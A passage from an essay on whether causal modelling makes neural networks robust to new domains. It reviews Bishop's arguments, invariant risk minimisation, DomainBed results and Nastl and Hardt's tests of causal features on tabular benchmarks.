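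One of Bishop's examples is a real case of this kind. Microsoft launched a chatbot called XiaoIce in China in 2014, and by August 2015 it had taken part in more than 10 billion conversations. The company then re-engineered it for young Americans as Tay, added filters, and released it on Twitter in March 2016. In less than a day, users had taught it to post racist messages. Bishop attributes this to Tay recognising nouns and verbs without knowing who Hitler was or what genocide meant. On his view, though, XiaoIce did not know these things either, and it did not collapse like this. The people who taught Tay those messages presumably knew who Hitler was, so understanding the words does not prevent anyone from posting them.

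Errors do not prove a lack of understanding either, since a radiologist who overlooks a shadow still understands what pneumonia is. Bishop's argument from adversarial examples is stronger. A network classified an altered toy turtle as a rifle, but people still see a turtle, and Bishop says this is because they know what turtles are and can ignore incidental details. His explanation is plausible for people, but a program that ignored the same details would make the same correct judgements, and the Chinese room argument does not rule out such a program.

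Bishop can consistently believe that a flawless program would understand nothing and that no program will ever be flawless, but he needs separate evidence for the second belief. The dancing with pixies argument does not provide it, because it concerns a single run whose inputs we already know. Brittleness is about inputs a system has not yet encountered. A table that matches a rock's states to a program's run on one patient's X-ray cannot be used to diagnose the next patient.

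Of the three arguments, only the one from Gödel's theorem has a consequence for behaviour. If it is sound, then for any machine there is some mathematical truth that people can establish and the machine cannot. Lucas claimed only that the mind was better than the machine in this respect. Penrose goes further and thinks a computer could not even simulate the relevant brain activity. We cannot infer from either claim whether a network trained on X-rays will work on images from a new scanner.

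The AI proofs of 2026 do not refute the argument. A program that listed every possible formal proof would eventually reach any theorem that has one, so Lucas and Penrose never had to deny that machines could prove hard theorems. But the proofs do make it harder to infer that a machine will be bad at mathematics because it supposedly lacks understanding.

None of the three arguments shows that causal models would fail to make networks more robust, and Bishop does not claim that they do. He calls causal methods a huge advance in the mathematics of causation and expects them to help with particular engineering tasks. He disagrees with Pearl about whether they could lead to a machine with a human-like mind. Bishop thinks that even a system with a complete explanatory model that accurately predicted future states would have no desires and so could not pursue goals of its own.

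### How Bishop's claims about networks have aged

Bishop also made claims about the networks of his day. These claims do not follow from the three arguments, and later systems have tested them.

A neural network turns each object or word into a list of numbers, which we can treat as a point in Euclidean space, at a definite distance from every other point. Bishop doubts that this suits a world full of discrete and vague things, and asks how "banana" and "door" would naturally be ordered. He concludes that ordinary networks are best suited to the kinds of problem that statisticians already solve by regression, and thinks that newer networks that generate pictures or text have the same limitation.

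The example of the banana and the door shows less than Bishop suggests. Points on a map have no natural ordering either, and a network does not have to treat every distance as meaningful. Language models still represent words as lists of numbers, yet in 2026 they wrote long formal proofs, which consist entirely of discrete symbols.

Bishop also quotes the Google engineer François Chollet, who wrote in 2018 that most programs either cannot be expressed as a deep learning model or could not be learned by one. Chollet may be right, but this now matters less in practice because a language model can write an ordinary program for a computer to run.

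When someone asked Siri, Apple's voice assistant, to add a litre of books to a shopping list, its response convinced Bishop that it did not understand books and liquids in anything like the way his five-year-old daughter did. This was always weak evidence, because one assistant's mistake is little guide to what programs in general can do. Still, much stronger models showed similar gaps in the potemkin tests.

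Bishop's claim about transfer has held up worst. He saw almost no progress towards machines that could seamlessly apply knowledge from one domain to another, and he expected none without genuine understanding. Most of the systems he discussed did one kind of task. A single language model can now attempt many kinds of professional work, and the disproof of Erdős's conjecture used ideas from one branch of mathematics in another.

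The transfer is still imperfect, as the models' failures on vertical text and on Epoch's work tasks show. Bishop correctly expected errors to continue, but so did people who blamed shortcuts or unfamiliar kinds of input, and one can also use their explanations to predict which changes should cause errors.

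## Does training for invariance make networks robust?

If a network fails because it relies on a shortcut, one remedy is to train it to ignore any cue whose link to the answer varies across domains. This is the main way researchers have tried to build causal ideas into neural network training. It can work on artificial problems, but in a large 2020 comparison it did no better on photographs than careful ordinary training.

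### Causes as stable predictors

The idea rests on a fact about direct causes, which Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned into a method. If we know all the direct causes of a variable Y, we can write

Y = g(direct causes of Y, noise)

As with any mechanism in a causal model, g and the noise distribution stay the same when someone changes another part of the system.

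Invariant causal prediction uses this fact in reverse. It takes data from several domains and tests whether each subset of the measured variables predicts Y the same way in all of them. The true set of direct causes should pass, but other subsets may pass too, so the method reports as causes only the variables that belong to every passing subset. If the domains are all alike, even the empty subset passes and the method reports no causes. Reporting only the shared variables keeps the risk of naming a false cause low. The user does not have to know what differs between the domains.

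The method assumes that nothing has changed the mechanism for Y itself and, in its main form, that no hidden confounder affects Y. It also needs meaningful variables, and not too many of them, because even twenty variables have more than a million subsets. The pixels of an X-ray meet neither requirement, since there are far more than twenty of them and none causes pneumonia.

### Learning the stable features

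Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, proposed letting a network learn the stable features instead of choosing among given variables. They start with a small example, in which x₁ causes y and y causes x₂:

- x₁ = noise with variance v
- y = x₁ + noise with variance v
- x₂ = y + noise with variance 1

The value of v is 10 in one training domain and 20 in the other. The best linear prediction of y from both inputs is 0.09x₁ + 0.91x₂ in the first domain and 0.05x₁ + 0.95x₂ in the second. The best prediction from the cause alone is x₁ in both. A model trained in the ordinary way relies mostly on x₂ because that gives a much lower average error. If someone then sets x₂ to a million, the model's predictions will be wrong by more than 900,000, while predictions from x₁ alone will be as good as before.

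Invariant risk minimisation, or IRM, divides a network into two parts. The representation Φ turns an input into features, and the classifier w turns the features into a prediction. With Rᵉ for the average loss in domain e, the aim is to choose Φ and w so as to

minimise Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ), where w is the best possible classifier for Φ in every training domain

The sum is the same as in ordinary training. The condition means that, given the features Φ, a single w must be optimal in every domain. In the small example, a representation that keeps x₂ violates this condition because the best weights differ between the domains.

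This is a two-level problem, since checking any candidate Φ means solving a separate training problem in each domain. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore use an approximation. Φ becomes the whole network, w becomes a single number that multiplies its output, and training minimises

Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · (slope of Rᵉ(w·Φ) at w = 1)² ]

The first term measures prediction error. The second is a penalty on the gradient, which here is a slope. If making all the outputs slightly larger or smaller would reduce the loss in some domain, the slope there is not zero and the penalty is positive. The number λ sets the penalty's weight, and with λ at zero the method is ordinary training.

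### Coloured digits

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on Colored MNIST, a version of the MNIST handwritten digits in which colour is a shortcut. The task is to tell low digits (0 to 4) from high ones (5 to 9), but a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so shape matches the label only 75% of the time. Each digit is red or green, and its colour matches the label 80% of the time in one training domain, 90% in the other, and only 10% in the test domain.

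We can work out the penalty for two simple predictors, with the label, colour and shape each coded as +1 or −1 and the loss equal to half the squared difference between prediction and label. The best prediction from colour alone is 0.6 times the colour in the first domain and 0.8 times in the second. A predictor that outputs 0.7 times the colour has slopes of +0.07 and −0.07, because 0.7 is too large for the first domain and too small for the second. A predictor that outputs 0.5 times the shape has a slope of zero in both. The colour predictor's losses add up to 0.51 and the shape predictor's to 0.75, so the shape predictor has the lower penalised loss only if λ is above about 24.

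In the experiment, the networks had these accuracies:

| Training | Training domains | Test domain |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary, on grey digits | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible without colour | 75% | 75% |

IRM lost some accuracy in training but kept most of the rest when the colours were reversed. Unlike training on grey digits, it did not require anyone to identify colour as the problem beforehand. But *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) points out that Arjovsky and colleagues had tried many random settings for IRM and chosen the network partly by its score on the test domain. They had not tuned ordinary training in this way. When Kamath and colleagues compared the spread of results over random settings, IRM still did clearly better on the original task. Yet if they chose the network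 by its results in the training domains, its test loss was worse than that of always predicting zero.

### Choosing the domains

IRM also depends on how we divide the data into domains. Suppose each of the two invented hospitals is a domain. A patient with a shadow has a 73% chance of pneumonia at hospital A and a 31% chance at hospital B, so the shadow alone fails IRM's condition. The shadow and marker together pass it, because the condition compares domains only where the same features occur in both, and marker A never occurs at hospital B. Full IRM would therefore keep the shortcut.

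Now suppose the domains are two years, and the pneumonia rates move from 40% and 10% in the first year to 30% and 20% in the second. The chance of pneumonia given a shadow is 57% in both years, while the chance given a shadow and marker A falls from 73% to 63%. IRM would drop the marker, as we want. This works only because the overall pneumonia rate stayed at 25%. IRM's condition suits features that cause the label, but the shadow is an effect of pneumonia.

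So although IRM needs no causal graph, it needs someone to group the data in a way that exposes the shortcut.

### How many domains are enough

Arjovsky and colleagues proved that if a predictor is invariant across enough sufficiently different training domains, it is invariant across all the domains they consider. Their proof covers only linear models. Papers on later variants, such as *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) and *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021), also describe this restriction.

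*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) calculates how many training domains IRM needs in a simple model of classification. Some features have a fixed relation to the label, and d unstable features have a relation that varies between domains. In the linear case, IRM finds the right predictor if there are more than d training domains. With d or fewer, there is generally a predictor that satisfies IRM's condition, relies on unstable features and has a lower training error than the right one.

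With too few training domains, an unstable combination of cues can look invariant. For example, cue one might average +1 for ill patients and −1 for healthy ones in the first domain, while cue two averages +3 and −3. In the second domain, these averages are swapped. Each cue alone is unstable, but their sum averages +4 and −4 in both domains, so it passes as invariant. If both cues reverse in a new hospital, the sum will point to the wrong diagnosis. A third training domain in which both cues were weak would have revealed that the sum was unstable. But an X-ray network might have hundreds of such cues, and ruling out their unstable combinations could take hundreds of hospitals, which few studies have.

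The result for nonlinear networks is worse. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that ignores the unstable features for inputs close to the training data and uses them everywhere else. Its IRM penalty is tiny because almost every training example falls in the region where it ignores them. In a sufficiently different domain, nearly every example falls outside that region, where the predictor gives the same answers as one trained in the ordinary way. If the relationship between the unstable features and the label reverses, it is wrong almost every time. The same construction works against several of IRM's successors, including methods that penalise differences in error between domains.

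This proves that IRM's objective permits such a predictor, but not that training would find it. Kamath and colleagues also note that the construction relies on training domains that barely overlap, so a network can in effect memorise them. Still, the guarantee was supposed to cover exactly the new domains that differ most from the training data.

### When IRM does worse than ordinary training

Kamath and colleagues found a different fault in the practical version of IRM, which appears even with unlimited data. They reduced Colored MNIST to two yes-or-no inputs, shape and colour, and made shape the better cue. Shape matches the label 90% of the time, while colour matches it 80% and 75% of the time in the two training domains and 10% in the test domain. The average loss in the test domain was 0.18 for full IRM, 0.28 for ordinary training and 0.38 for practical IRM.

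The practical version fails here because its penalty measures only whether multiplying every output by the same number would reduce the overall error. When colour is right 80% of the time, the predictor outputs 0.96 if shape and colour agree, where 0.95 would be best, and 0.29 if they disagree, where 0.38 would be best. Because one output is too high and the other too low, no single multiplier can correct both. The slope of the error with respect to the multiplier is therefore zero, and there is no penalty. The errors cancel however reliable colour is, so adding more training domains of the same kind does not help.

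All three predictors give the same yes-or-no answers in this example and differ only in their confidence. That difference matters in a hospital that acts on an estimated risk, but less than a reversed diagnosis would. When Kamath and colleagues trained real networks on a matching set of coloured digits, practical IRM and ordinary training did about equally badly. IRM's disadvantage became clearer with a network that processed shape and colour separately.

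Finite samples also cause problems for IRM, because no useful feature in them has exactly the same relation to the label in every domain. Requiring exact invariance can then rule out every predictor except one that always outputs zero, and there is no agreed way to choose a λ that allows the right amount of deviation.

### A fair comparison

By 2020 there were dozens of methods for coping with new domains, but their inventors had tested them on different data, with different networks and different ways of choosing settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who had both worked on IRM, built a common test called DomainBed for *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020). The first version compared nine methods, including IRM and ordinary training, on seven collections of pictures. Each time, they hid one domain and trained on the rest. They tried 20 random settings for every method and repeated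 the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in all.

Ordinary training averaged 67.0% accuracy in the hidden domains, and IRM averaged 66.0%. The best method, which matches the features' averages and correlations across domains, reached 67.2%. For these results, the settings were chosen using spare examples from the training domains. Under two other ways of choosing them, no method beat ordinary training by more than one percentage point either.

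Careful tuning explains part of this. With a larger network, more data augmentation and a proper search for settings, ordinary training beat the best published results on four of the collections. On a mixture of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, it scored 85.7%, compared with an earlier best of 84.5%. Some of the gains that researchers had credited to their methods may have come from comparing them with poorly tuned baselines.

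On Colored MNIST, IRM outperformed ordinary training only when settings were chosen using the hidden domain. With settings chosen on the training domains, average accuracy over the three possible hidden domains was 52.0% for ordinary training and 51.8% for IRM. With settings chosen on the hidden domain itself, it was 58.5% for ordinary training and 70.2% for IRM. A network that uses colour does well in the training domains, so choosing settings by accuracy there tends to favour networks that rely on this shortcut. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider a test valid if it uses the hidden domain to choose settings, and they argue that a method without its own way of choosing settings is incomplete.

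DomainBed is weaker evidence against causal ideas than it may appear. Apart from Colored MNIST, its datasets, like most popular benchmarks, probably rarely make relying on a shortcut harmful. The networks are also small and old by present standards. The study still shows that IRM was not a general solution to changing conditions, and that its one large success required information nobody would have in a new hospital.

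### Training for the worst case

A more recent approach relies on people to supply some causal knowledge, rather than on the domains to reveal it. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2025) uses data from several domains and a causal graph that marks which mechanisms may differ in a new domain. This is often too little information to calculate a network's error in the new domain, but it can be enough to calculate the highest possible error.

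Suppose we know that pneumonia rates at the invented hospitals may change but the way pneumonia produces shadows will not. The shadow rule is correct for 80% of the ill and 80% of the healthy, so its accuracy stays at 80% whatever the rates become. The accuracy of the rule that also uses the marker could fall to 40% if everyone at hospital A were healthy and everyone at hospital B were ill.

The researchers' training method repeats two steps. It searches for a domain that fits the data and the graph but makes the current classifier perform as badly as possible, then retrains the classifier to minimize its largest error across all the domains found so far. In the graph for Colored MNIST, the mechanism for colour may change. The first domain the search produced linked colour almost perfectly to the label, so the retrained classifier used colour. The next domain reversed the link, and the classifier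 learned to use the digit's shape after training on both.

The method that used the causal graph had a worst-case error of about 25%, the lowest possible, compared with 65% for IRM and 95% for ordinary training. Jalaldoust and colleagues say the comparison is not direct, because the other methods could not use the graph. A network trained on grey digits also had a worst-case error of 25%, and anyone who knows that colour is unreliable can remove it. The method should be more useful where nobody can delete the unstable part, or where a hospital needs an upper limit on a network's error, though that limit is reliable only if the graph is accurate.

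They also give an example in which the safest predictor does not use causes. The outcome has ten direct causes, and a predictor based on all of them is wrong 20% of the time in every domain. A predictor based on a single effect of the outcome is wrong only 3% to 5% of the time, because the mechanism that produces this effect barely changes between domains. Their method found the predictor that uses the effect. Restricting a network to causes here would have reduced its accuracy without making it safer.

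### Remedies without a causal model

The simplest remedy for a known shortcut is to remove its correlation with the label. If we print a random marker on every X-ray before training, the marker no longer predicts pneumonia, so using it doesn't improve the network's predictions. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe data augmentation as this kind of feature removal. Augmentation requires no causal graph or division of the data into domains, but someone has to know which cue to randomise and be able to do so without damaging the useful part of the image. Random markers would not have been enough for Zech and colleagues, whose network could identify the hospital from most regions of the X-ray.

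Generative classifiers do not require anyone to name the cue. An ordinary classifier learns the probability of each label given the picture, whereas a generative classifier learns the probability of the picture given each label, then uses Bayes' theorem to infer the label. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) uses a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, to classify pictures. The researchers add noise to a picture, have the model remove it once for each possible label, and choose the label for which it removes the noise most accurately.

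They compared this with ordinary training on five benchmarks, without using knowledge of the shortcut to choose any settings. One benchmark, Waterbirds, contains pictures of land and water birds in which the background usually, but not always, matches the bird. On the group of pictures where each method did worst, accuracy was 32.2% for ordinary training and 79.4% for the generative classifier. On tissue slides from a new hospital, accuracy rose from 78.3% to 90.8%. The gains on satellite pictures and online comments were about eight points each, but average accuracy on the comments under familiar conditions fell from 90.6% to 79.8%. On photographs of faces, the generative classifier reached 69.4% in the worst group, but training on equal numbers from each class reached 68.9%.

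Li and colleagues explain the gains by what each kind of network has to learn. Once a shortcut gives the right label for most examples, an ordinary network has almost no error left on them and stops learning from them. A generative network has to model the whole image, so it keeps learning about the bird as well as the background. In their measurements on the online comments, the training signal from typical examples soon faded in the ordinary network but not in the generative one, which fits this explanation.

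With unlimited data, however, a generative classifier would use the marker just as an ordinary one would. In the invented hospitals, 80% of the ill and 40% of the healthy have marker A. Combining these figures with those for the shadow gives a 73% chance of pneumonia for a shadow with marker A and 31% for a shadow with marker B, the same as a perfect ordinary classifier would calculate. Any advantage must come from how the networks learn from limited data, and in simulations by Li and colleagues it disappeared when the useful feature was itself noisy. They also think these classifiers currently take too much computation to run in practice. They trained every network from scratch, so their results do not show how much of the gain would remain after pretraining, which made ordinary networks much more accurate in Jeon's experiments.

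### What would settle the question

The methods have had their best results on different tests and with different kinds of help:

| Method | What someone must supply | Best result | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRM | Informative domains, a value for λ | 66.9% on reversed colours | 17.1% |
| Worst-case training | A graph of what may change | About 75% on the worst possible colours | About 5% |
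| Removing the cue | The name of the cue, a way to remove it | 73.0% on reversed colours | 17.1% |
| Generative classifier | Labels, much more computing | 79.4% on the worst group in Waterbirds | 32.2% |

The rows about colour suggest that knowing the shortcut matters more than the method for using that knowledge. To find out whether causal training adds anything, researchers would need real data in which a cue is known to change, such as X-rays from several dozen hospitals with different markers and machines. They would fix every setting before looking at any labels from the new hospitals. Causal and ordinary training would start from the same pretrained network and use the same background knowledge, so if the causal graph marks a cue as unstable, researchers could delete or randomise that cue for the ordinary network.

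Varying the number of training hospitals would test Rosenfeld and colleagues' prediction that IRM needs more domains than there are unstable features. Researchers should also run the worst-case method with a deliberately wrong graph. If the wrong graph helped as much as the right one, the benefit would come from something other than causal knowledge, such as more varied training pictures.

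## Do causes predict better than correlates in new domains?

IRM has to find stable features by itself, which may be too hard in images. In a table with named columns, such as age, education and blood pressure, people can pick out the causes by hand. Researchers can then train one model only on the causes and another on every column, including correlates, which predict the outcome without causing it. If causal knowledge makes predictions more reliable, the model trained only on causes should do better in a new domain.

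### The smallest worst-case error

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, set out the theorem behind this hope before testing it. Suppose that an outcome Y equals some function g of its direct causes plus random noise, and that the features X include all of those causes. In a new domain, outside interventions may set the features to any values, but they leave the equation for Y alone. Of all possible predictors f, the causal predictor g then has the smallest worst-case error:

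g = the f that minimises max E[(Y − f(X))²]

Here E stands for the average, and the maximum is over all interventions on the features.

The reason is simple. If an intervention sets the features to x, the average squared error of g is σ², the variance of the noise, because the equation for Y has not changed. Any other predictor has an average squared error of

σ² + (g(x) − f(x))²

Wherever f differs from g, some intervention makes f worse than g, and no intervention makes it better.

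This guarantee covers only the worst case. In milder cases a correlate can be worth using, as a small example shows:

- Y = X₁ + noise with variance 1
- X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1

The best prediction from the cause alone is X₁, with an average squared error of 1. In the training domain, the average of X₁ and X₂ has a lower error of 0.5, because X₂ contains information about the noise in Y. If a new domain adds s to X₂, this error rises to 0.5 + s²/4. The causal predictor is better only when s exceeds √2, or about 1.41 times the standard deviation of the noise in X₂.

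| Change in the new domain | Error using X₁ | Error using the average of X₁ and X₂ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.5 |
| X₂ rises by 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| X₂ rises by 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| X₂ rises by 5 | 1 | 6.75 |
| An unmeasured cause raises Y by 2 | 5 | 1.5 |

The last row doesn't meet the theorem's conditions, because a cause is missing from the features. Here the effect, X₂, is the safer predictor because it rises with Y. The average therefore captures half of the change in Y, while X₁ captures none.

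Even a large shift in X₂ may not matter much if it is rare. Suppose nine new domains leave X₂ alone and a tenth adds 4 to it. The predictor that uses both features has an error of 4.5 in the tenth domain but only 0.9 on average, which still beats the causal predictor. A hospital that must avoid large errors might prefer the causal predictor anyway.

Nastl and Hardt found much the same in simulations, where they shifted the outcome, the features or the confounders by up to 10 units. Using all the features gave the best predictions, except that using the causes alone was better when only the effects of the outcome shifted and the shift was large.

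### Sixteen tasks with named features

Their main test used real data on health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. It included 16 prediction tasks, 14 of them from TableShift, a benchmark that Josh Gardner and colleagues built to test models on tables from new domains. In each task, one group of people or institutions serves as the new domain.

| Task | Trained on | Tested on | Causal features | Causal and arguably causal | All features |
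|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | White respondents | Other racial groups | 4 | 17 | 25 |
| High income | Most US regions | New England | 4 | 15 | 23 |
| High blood pressure | People not overweight | Overweight or obese people | 5 | 14 | 18 |
| Voting | Outside the South | The South | 8 | 36 | 54 |
| Death in hospital | Intensive care patients without Medicare | Those with Medicare | 5 | 1,445 | 7,491 |

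Nastl and Hardt sorted the features using published research and a doctor's advice. They called a feature causal only if it almost certainly influences the outcome and it is hard to argue that the outcome influences it. For diabetes, four features qualified: education, sex, marital status and having smoked at least 100 cigarettes. Another 13 were arguably causal, including weight, diet, exercise and income. These may contribute to diabetes, but people also change their diet after a diagnosis, and the illness can limit their earnings. Six were anti-causal, including high blood pressure, strokes and health insurance. The last two, the state and the year of the survey, fit none of these groups.

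For each set of features, the researchers trained neural networks, ensembles of decision trees and methods designed for changing conditions. They tried 50 settings per method and chose among them using held-out examples from the training domains. They trained about 42,000 models for the main comparison.

In all 16 tasks, the full set of features had the best accuracy, or tied for the best within error bars, in both the familiar and the new domain. Adding the arguably causal features to the causal ones also helped in all 16 tasks, up to error bars.

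Using only causal features also didn't generally reduce the drop in accuracy between the original domain and the new one. In seven tasks, the model that used all the features lost significantly less accuracy than the causal one. The causal model lost less only in predicting death in hospital, where it gave the more common answer for everyone.

The strictly causal sets were weak from the start, and in seven tasks, models trained on them did little more than predict the majority answer. The causal set for income contained only age, sex, race and place of birth. It left out education and occupation because money also helps people study and choose their work. The diabetes table had no column for age or family history, so no selection from it could include every direct cause. Nastl and Hardt therefore tested the practical advice to use the causes one is sure of. They did not test the theorem,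 and they say that their findings do not contradict the theory.

The larger set is a fairer test of selecting causal features. Leaving out the remaining correlates did not make the models more stable, since in 15 tasks their loss of accuracy in the new domain was indistinguishable from that of models trained on all the features.

Most surprisingly, adding anti-causal features (effects of the outcome) to the causal or arguably causal ones improved accuracy in the new domain in all five tasks that had them. Yet models trained on the anti-causal features alone did no better in the familiar domain than always giving the same answer, and in two of the five tasks they did extremely badly in the new domain.

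### Mistakes in the sorting

Some of the sorting was debatable, so Nastl and Hardt checked whether a single mistake could have produced the result. They removed each causal feature in turn, and separately added each remaining feature to the larger set. They also tried 500 random sets of features for each of 14 tasks. They trained about 460,000 more models for these and other checks, and found only one task in which a smaller set clearly beat the full one. The random search still tested few of the possible sets, since the 23 features in the income task alone allow about eight million.

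The exception was ASSISTments, in which a model predicts whether a pupil will answer an online question correctly on the first attempt. The training data came from about 700 schools, and the new domain was ten other schools. The model was more accurate in the new schools when it could not see which skill, such as rounding, a question tested.

This exception does not support the claim that causes predict better in new domains, because the skill is one of the clearest causes in the study. The mix of skills differed greatly between schools, but Nastl and Hardt do not explain the effect. A skill's difficulty may depend on what a school has already taught, in which case the model may have learned a relation that held only in the training schools. Cartwright would expect this, since she argues that causes depend on local conditions.

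### Algorithms that look for causes

To see whether an algorithm could choose the features better than people did, Nastl and Hardt tried IRM and four related methods on the eight tasks with enough data from several training domains. None of them beat standard models trained on the causal and arguably causal features. Their accuracy usually fell between that of standard models trained on only the causal features and that of standard models trained on both kinds. The methods may have learned something similar to the hand-picked causes, or they may just have predicted poorly.

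The researchers also ran causal discovery algorithms, which are meant to infer causes from data. Invariant causal prediction, the method of Peters and colleagues, returned causes in only one of six tasks. The PC algorithm, which tests for conditional independences, returned some in four of 14 tasks. FCI, a related algorithm that allows for hidden confounders, did so in one of 14.

An algorithm can be right to return no causes when the data do not identify any. The causes that the algorithms did return were a bigger problem. For unemployment, PC listed occupation, which is plausible, but also whether the person had recently worked, which is a result of unemployment. Another algorithm, which could handle only a sample of 1,000 people, listed being born in South Dakota as the only cause of unemployment. For diabetes, PC and FCI both listed high blood pressure as the only cause, although Nastl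 and Hardt had classed it as an effect.

In all six cases where PC, FCI or invariant causal prediction identified causes, the larger, hand-picked set predicted better. The test somewhat disadvantaged PC and FCI, because the researchers had to sort continuous quantities into five bins before running them. But other users would face the same difficulty, since real tables often mix yes-or-no answers, categories and continuous measurements.

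### Whether the domains differ enough

Nastl and Hardt offer a simple reason why using all the available features, not just the causal ones, might work. If only the mix of people changes (covariate shift), the best prediction for each kind of person stays the same. The most accurate model in the old domain is then also the most accurate in the new one, and a causal predictor has no advantage.

Critics can object that TableShift may lack the large changes that causal predictors are meant to withstand. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* makes a similar criticism of most popular benchmarks and recommends building tests from natural interventions, such as a pandemic. Its lead author, Olawale Salaudeen, said in Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* that researchers tend to assume that standard training on very large datasets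 guarantees accuracy in use, but that some critical situations demand more robustness.

The objection is reasonable, but it does not explain all of Nastl and Hardt's results. In the two tasks where the anti-causal features alone did extremely badly, something about those features must have changed, yet adding them still improved the combined model. Larger changes have not always favoured causal methods either. *OoD-Bench* (2021) compared methods on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, and NICO, which shows animals and objects in varied settings. No method beat ordinary training by a large margin on either, and IRM did not beat it at all.

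Nastl and Hardt's main comparison uses average accuracy over a whole domain, which could also hide people for whom the correlates make predictions worse. Salaudeen and colleagues found that averages hid such failures on other benchmarks.

A dataset with a harmful shortcut can show whether causal predictors still predict well when a correlate fails, but not how often correlates fail. Researchers who counted only datasets on which ordinary training does badly would therefore exaggerate the practical value of causal predictors. A hospital buying a model needs to know both how well it predicts when a correlate fails and how often such failures occur.

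### Causes missing from the tables

Correlates may have helped because they carry information about unmeasured causes. When Nastl and Hardt removed non-causal features one at a time, accuracy in the new domain sometimes fell. Opinions on abortion and gun control helped to predict who voted, perhaps because they indicate social groups with different attitudes to voting. A patient's hospital helped to predict sepsis, perhaps because hospitals serve people with different risks.

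Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Shift Happens* that hidden confounders explain the whole pattern. A state's economic policies, for instance, may affect both household incomes and who receives food stamps. If the policies differ between states but are missing from the data, the relation between income and food stamps differs too, even if every causal mechanism is the same.

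Such a confounder can even reverse an apparent relation. Suppose Y rises from 11 to 13 as X rises from 1 to 3 in one domain, and from 6 to 8 as X rises from 6 to 8 in another. Y rises with X in both, but a line fitted to the pooled data slopes downwards. In a simulation of this kind, Reddy and colleagues found that IRM and two other robust methods got the direction wrong, as ordinary training did. Giving the model the average and spread of X in each domain corrected the direction. Adding a proxy, a feature that varies with the hidden confounder, reduced the error further.

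Their more general theorem is less convincing. It implies that when there is a hidden confounder, features are exactly as informative about the outcome in pooled data as they are on average within each domain. The two invented hospitals are a counterexample. The marker helps predict pneumonia in the pooled films, but within either hospital every film has the same marker, so it does not help the prediction. The simpler point about proxies does not depend on this theorem.

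The evidence for hidden confounders in the real tables is indirect. Reddy and colleagues measured changes in the features, in the outcomes and in the relation between them. A shifting confounder would produce all three, but so would several separate changes. They also asked GPT-4o to suggest possible confounders, but these are only hypotheses.

Their own accuracy figures complicate the picture slightly. They averaged each method's accuracy in new domains over TableShift tasks and five random settings, without tuning:

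| Method | Causal features | Causal and arguably causal | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Ordinary neural network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| Group DRO (reduces the worst group's error) | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| IRM | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |
| VREx (penalises uneven errors) | 56.6% | 63.5% | 63.1% |

Dropping the remaining correlates lowered the ordinary network's performance by 1.7 percentage points in familiar domains and raised it by about half a point in new ones. The causal theory predicts this kind of trade-off, but the gain is small, and careful tuning could easily erase it. The strictly causal set did worst with every method.

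If Reddy and colleagues are right about the confounders, the results on these tables do not contradict the theorem, because the tables do not meet its conditions. In practice, though, someone with an incomplete list of causes should add good proxies instead of removing everything that is not a cause.

### Causal knowledge as a hint

One compromise is to favour causes without excluding other variables. *CAFE* (Malarkkan, Ying and colleagues, 2026) does this in automated feature engineering, in which a program builds new columns from existing ones, for example by dividing one by another. The program first estimates a causal graph from the data and uses it to sort the columns into direct causes, indirect causes and others. It then learns by trial and error which combinations improve predictions, with a bonus for using likely causes.

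They tested it on US census data, from the same survey that supplied four of Nastl and Hardt's tasks. They scored predictions with F1, as Koh and colleagues did for the wildlife cameras. For an income model trained in California and tested in Ohio, the score fell from 0.799 to 0.737 with CAFE and from 0.811 to 0.688 with the original columns. Across this test and two others, scores fell by 5% to 9% with CAFE, 13% to 18% with the original columns, and 22% to 51% with a similar program that had no causal guidance.

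This is the best result for causal knowledge on tables of this kind, but it does not contradict Nastl and Hardt, because CAFE could use every column and the comparison did not include a model restricted to causes. The prediction model ran at its default settings, so better tuning might have narrowed the gap.

Some of the benefit could come from dividing the columns into groups at all, which makes the search easier. Malarkkan and colleagues checked this by replacing the causal groups with random ones. Compared with random groups, groups based on correlation improved performance by 2% to 6%, and causal groups improved it by 5% to 12%. The researchers report these gains for a selection of datasets but not separately for the census shifts, so it is unclear how much of the robustness came from causal information.

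They also tested CAFE where its assumptions fail. When they hid one true cause in simulated industrial data, CAFE still outperformed the version without causal guidance by 4.3%, but hiding three causes reduced the lead to 1.2%. A large enough change to the mechanism that produces the outcome eliminated the lead.

### Pneumonia patients treated at home

Nastl and Hardt themselves suggest a case that might favour causal methods. In the 1990s, Gregory Cooper and colleagues used records from 78 US hospitals to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that doctors could safely treat low-risk patients at home. Rich Caruana and colleagues later pointed out that patients with asthma died less often than other patients because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. A program trained on these records might therefore recommend treating patients with asthma at home.

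Suppose 5% of the asthmatic patients die with intensive care, 20% would die without it, and 10% of the other patients die on an ordinary ward. A model trained on the records would rank the asthmatics as safer, and it would be right as long as hospitals kept treating them the same way. But sending them home is an intervention, so that decision depends on how many would die without intensive care rather than how many die with it.

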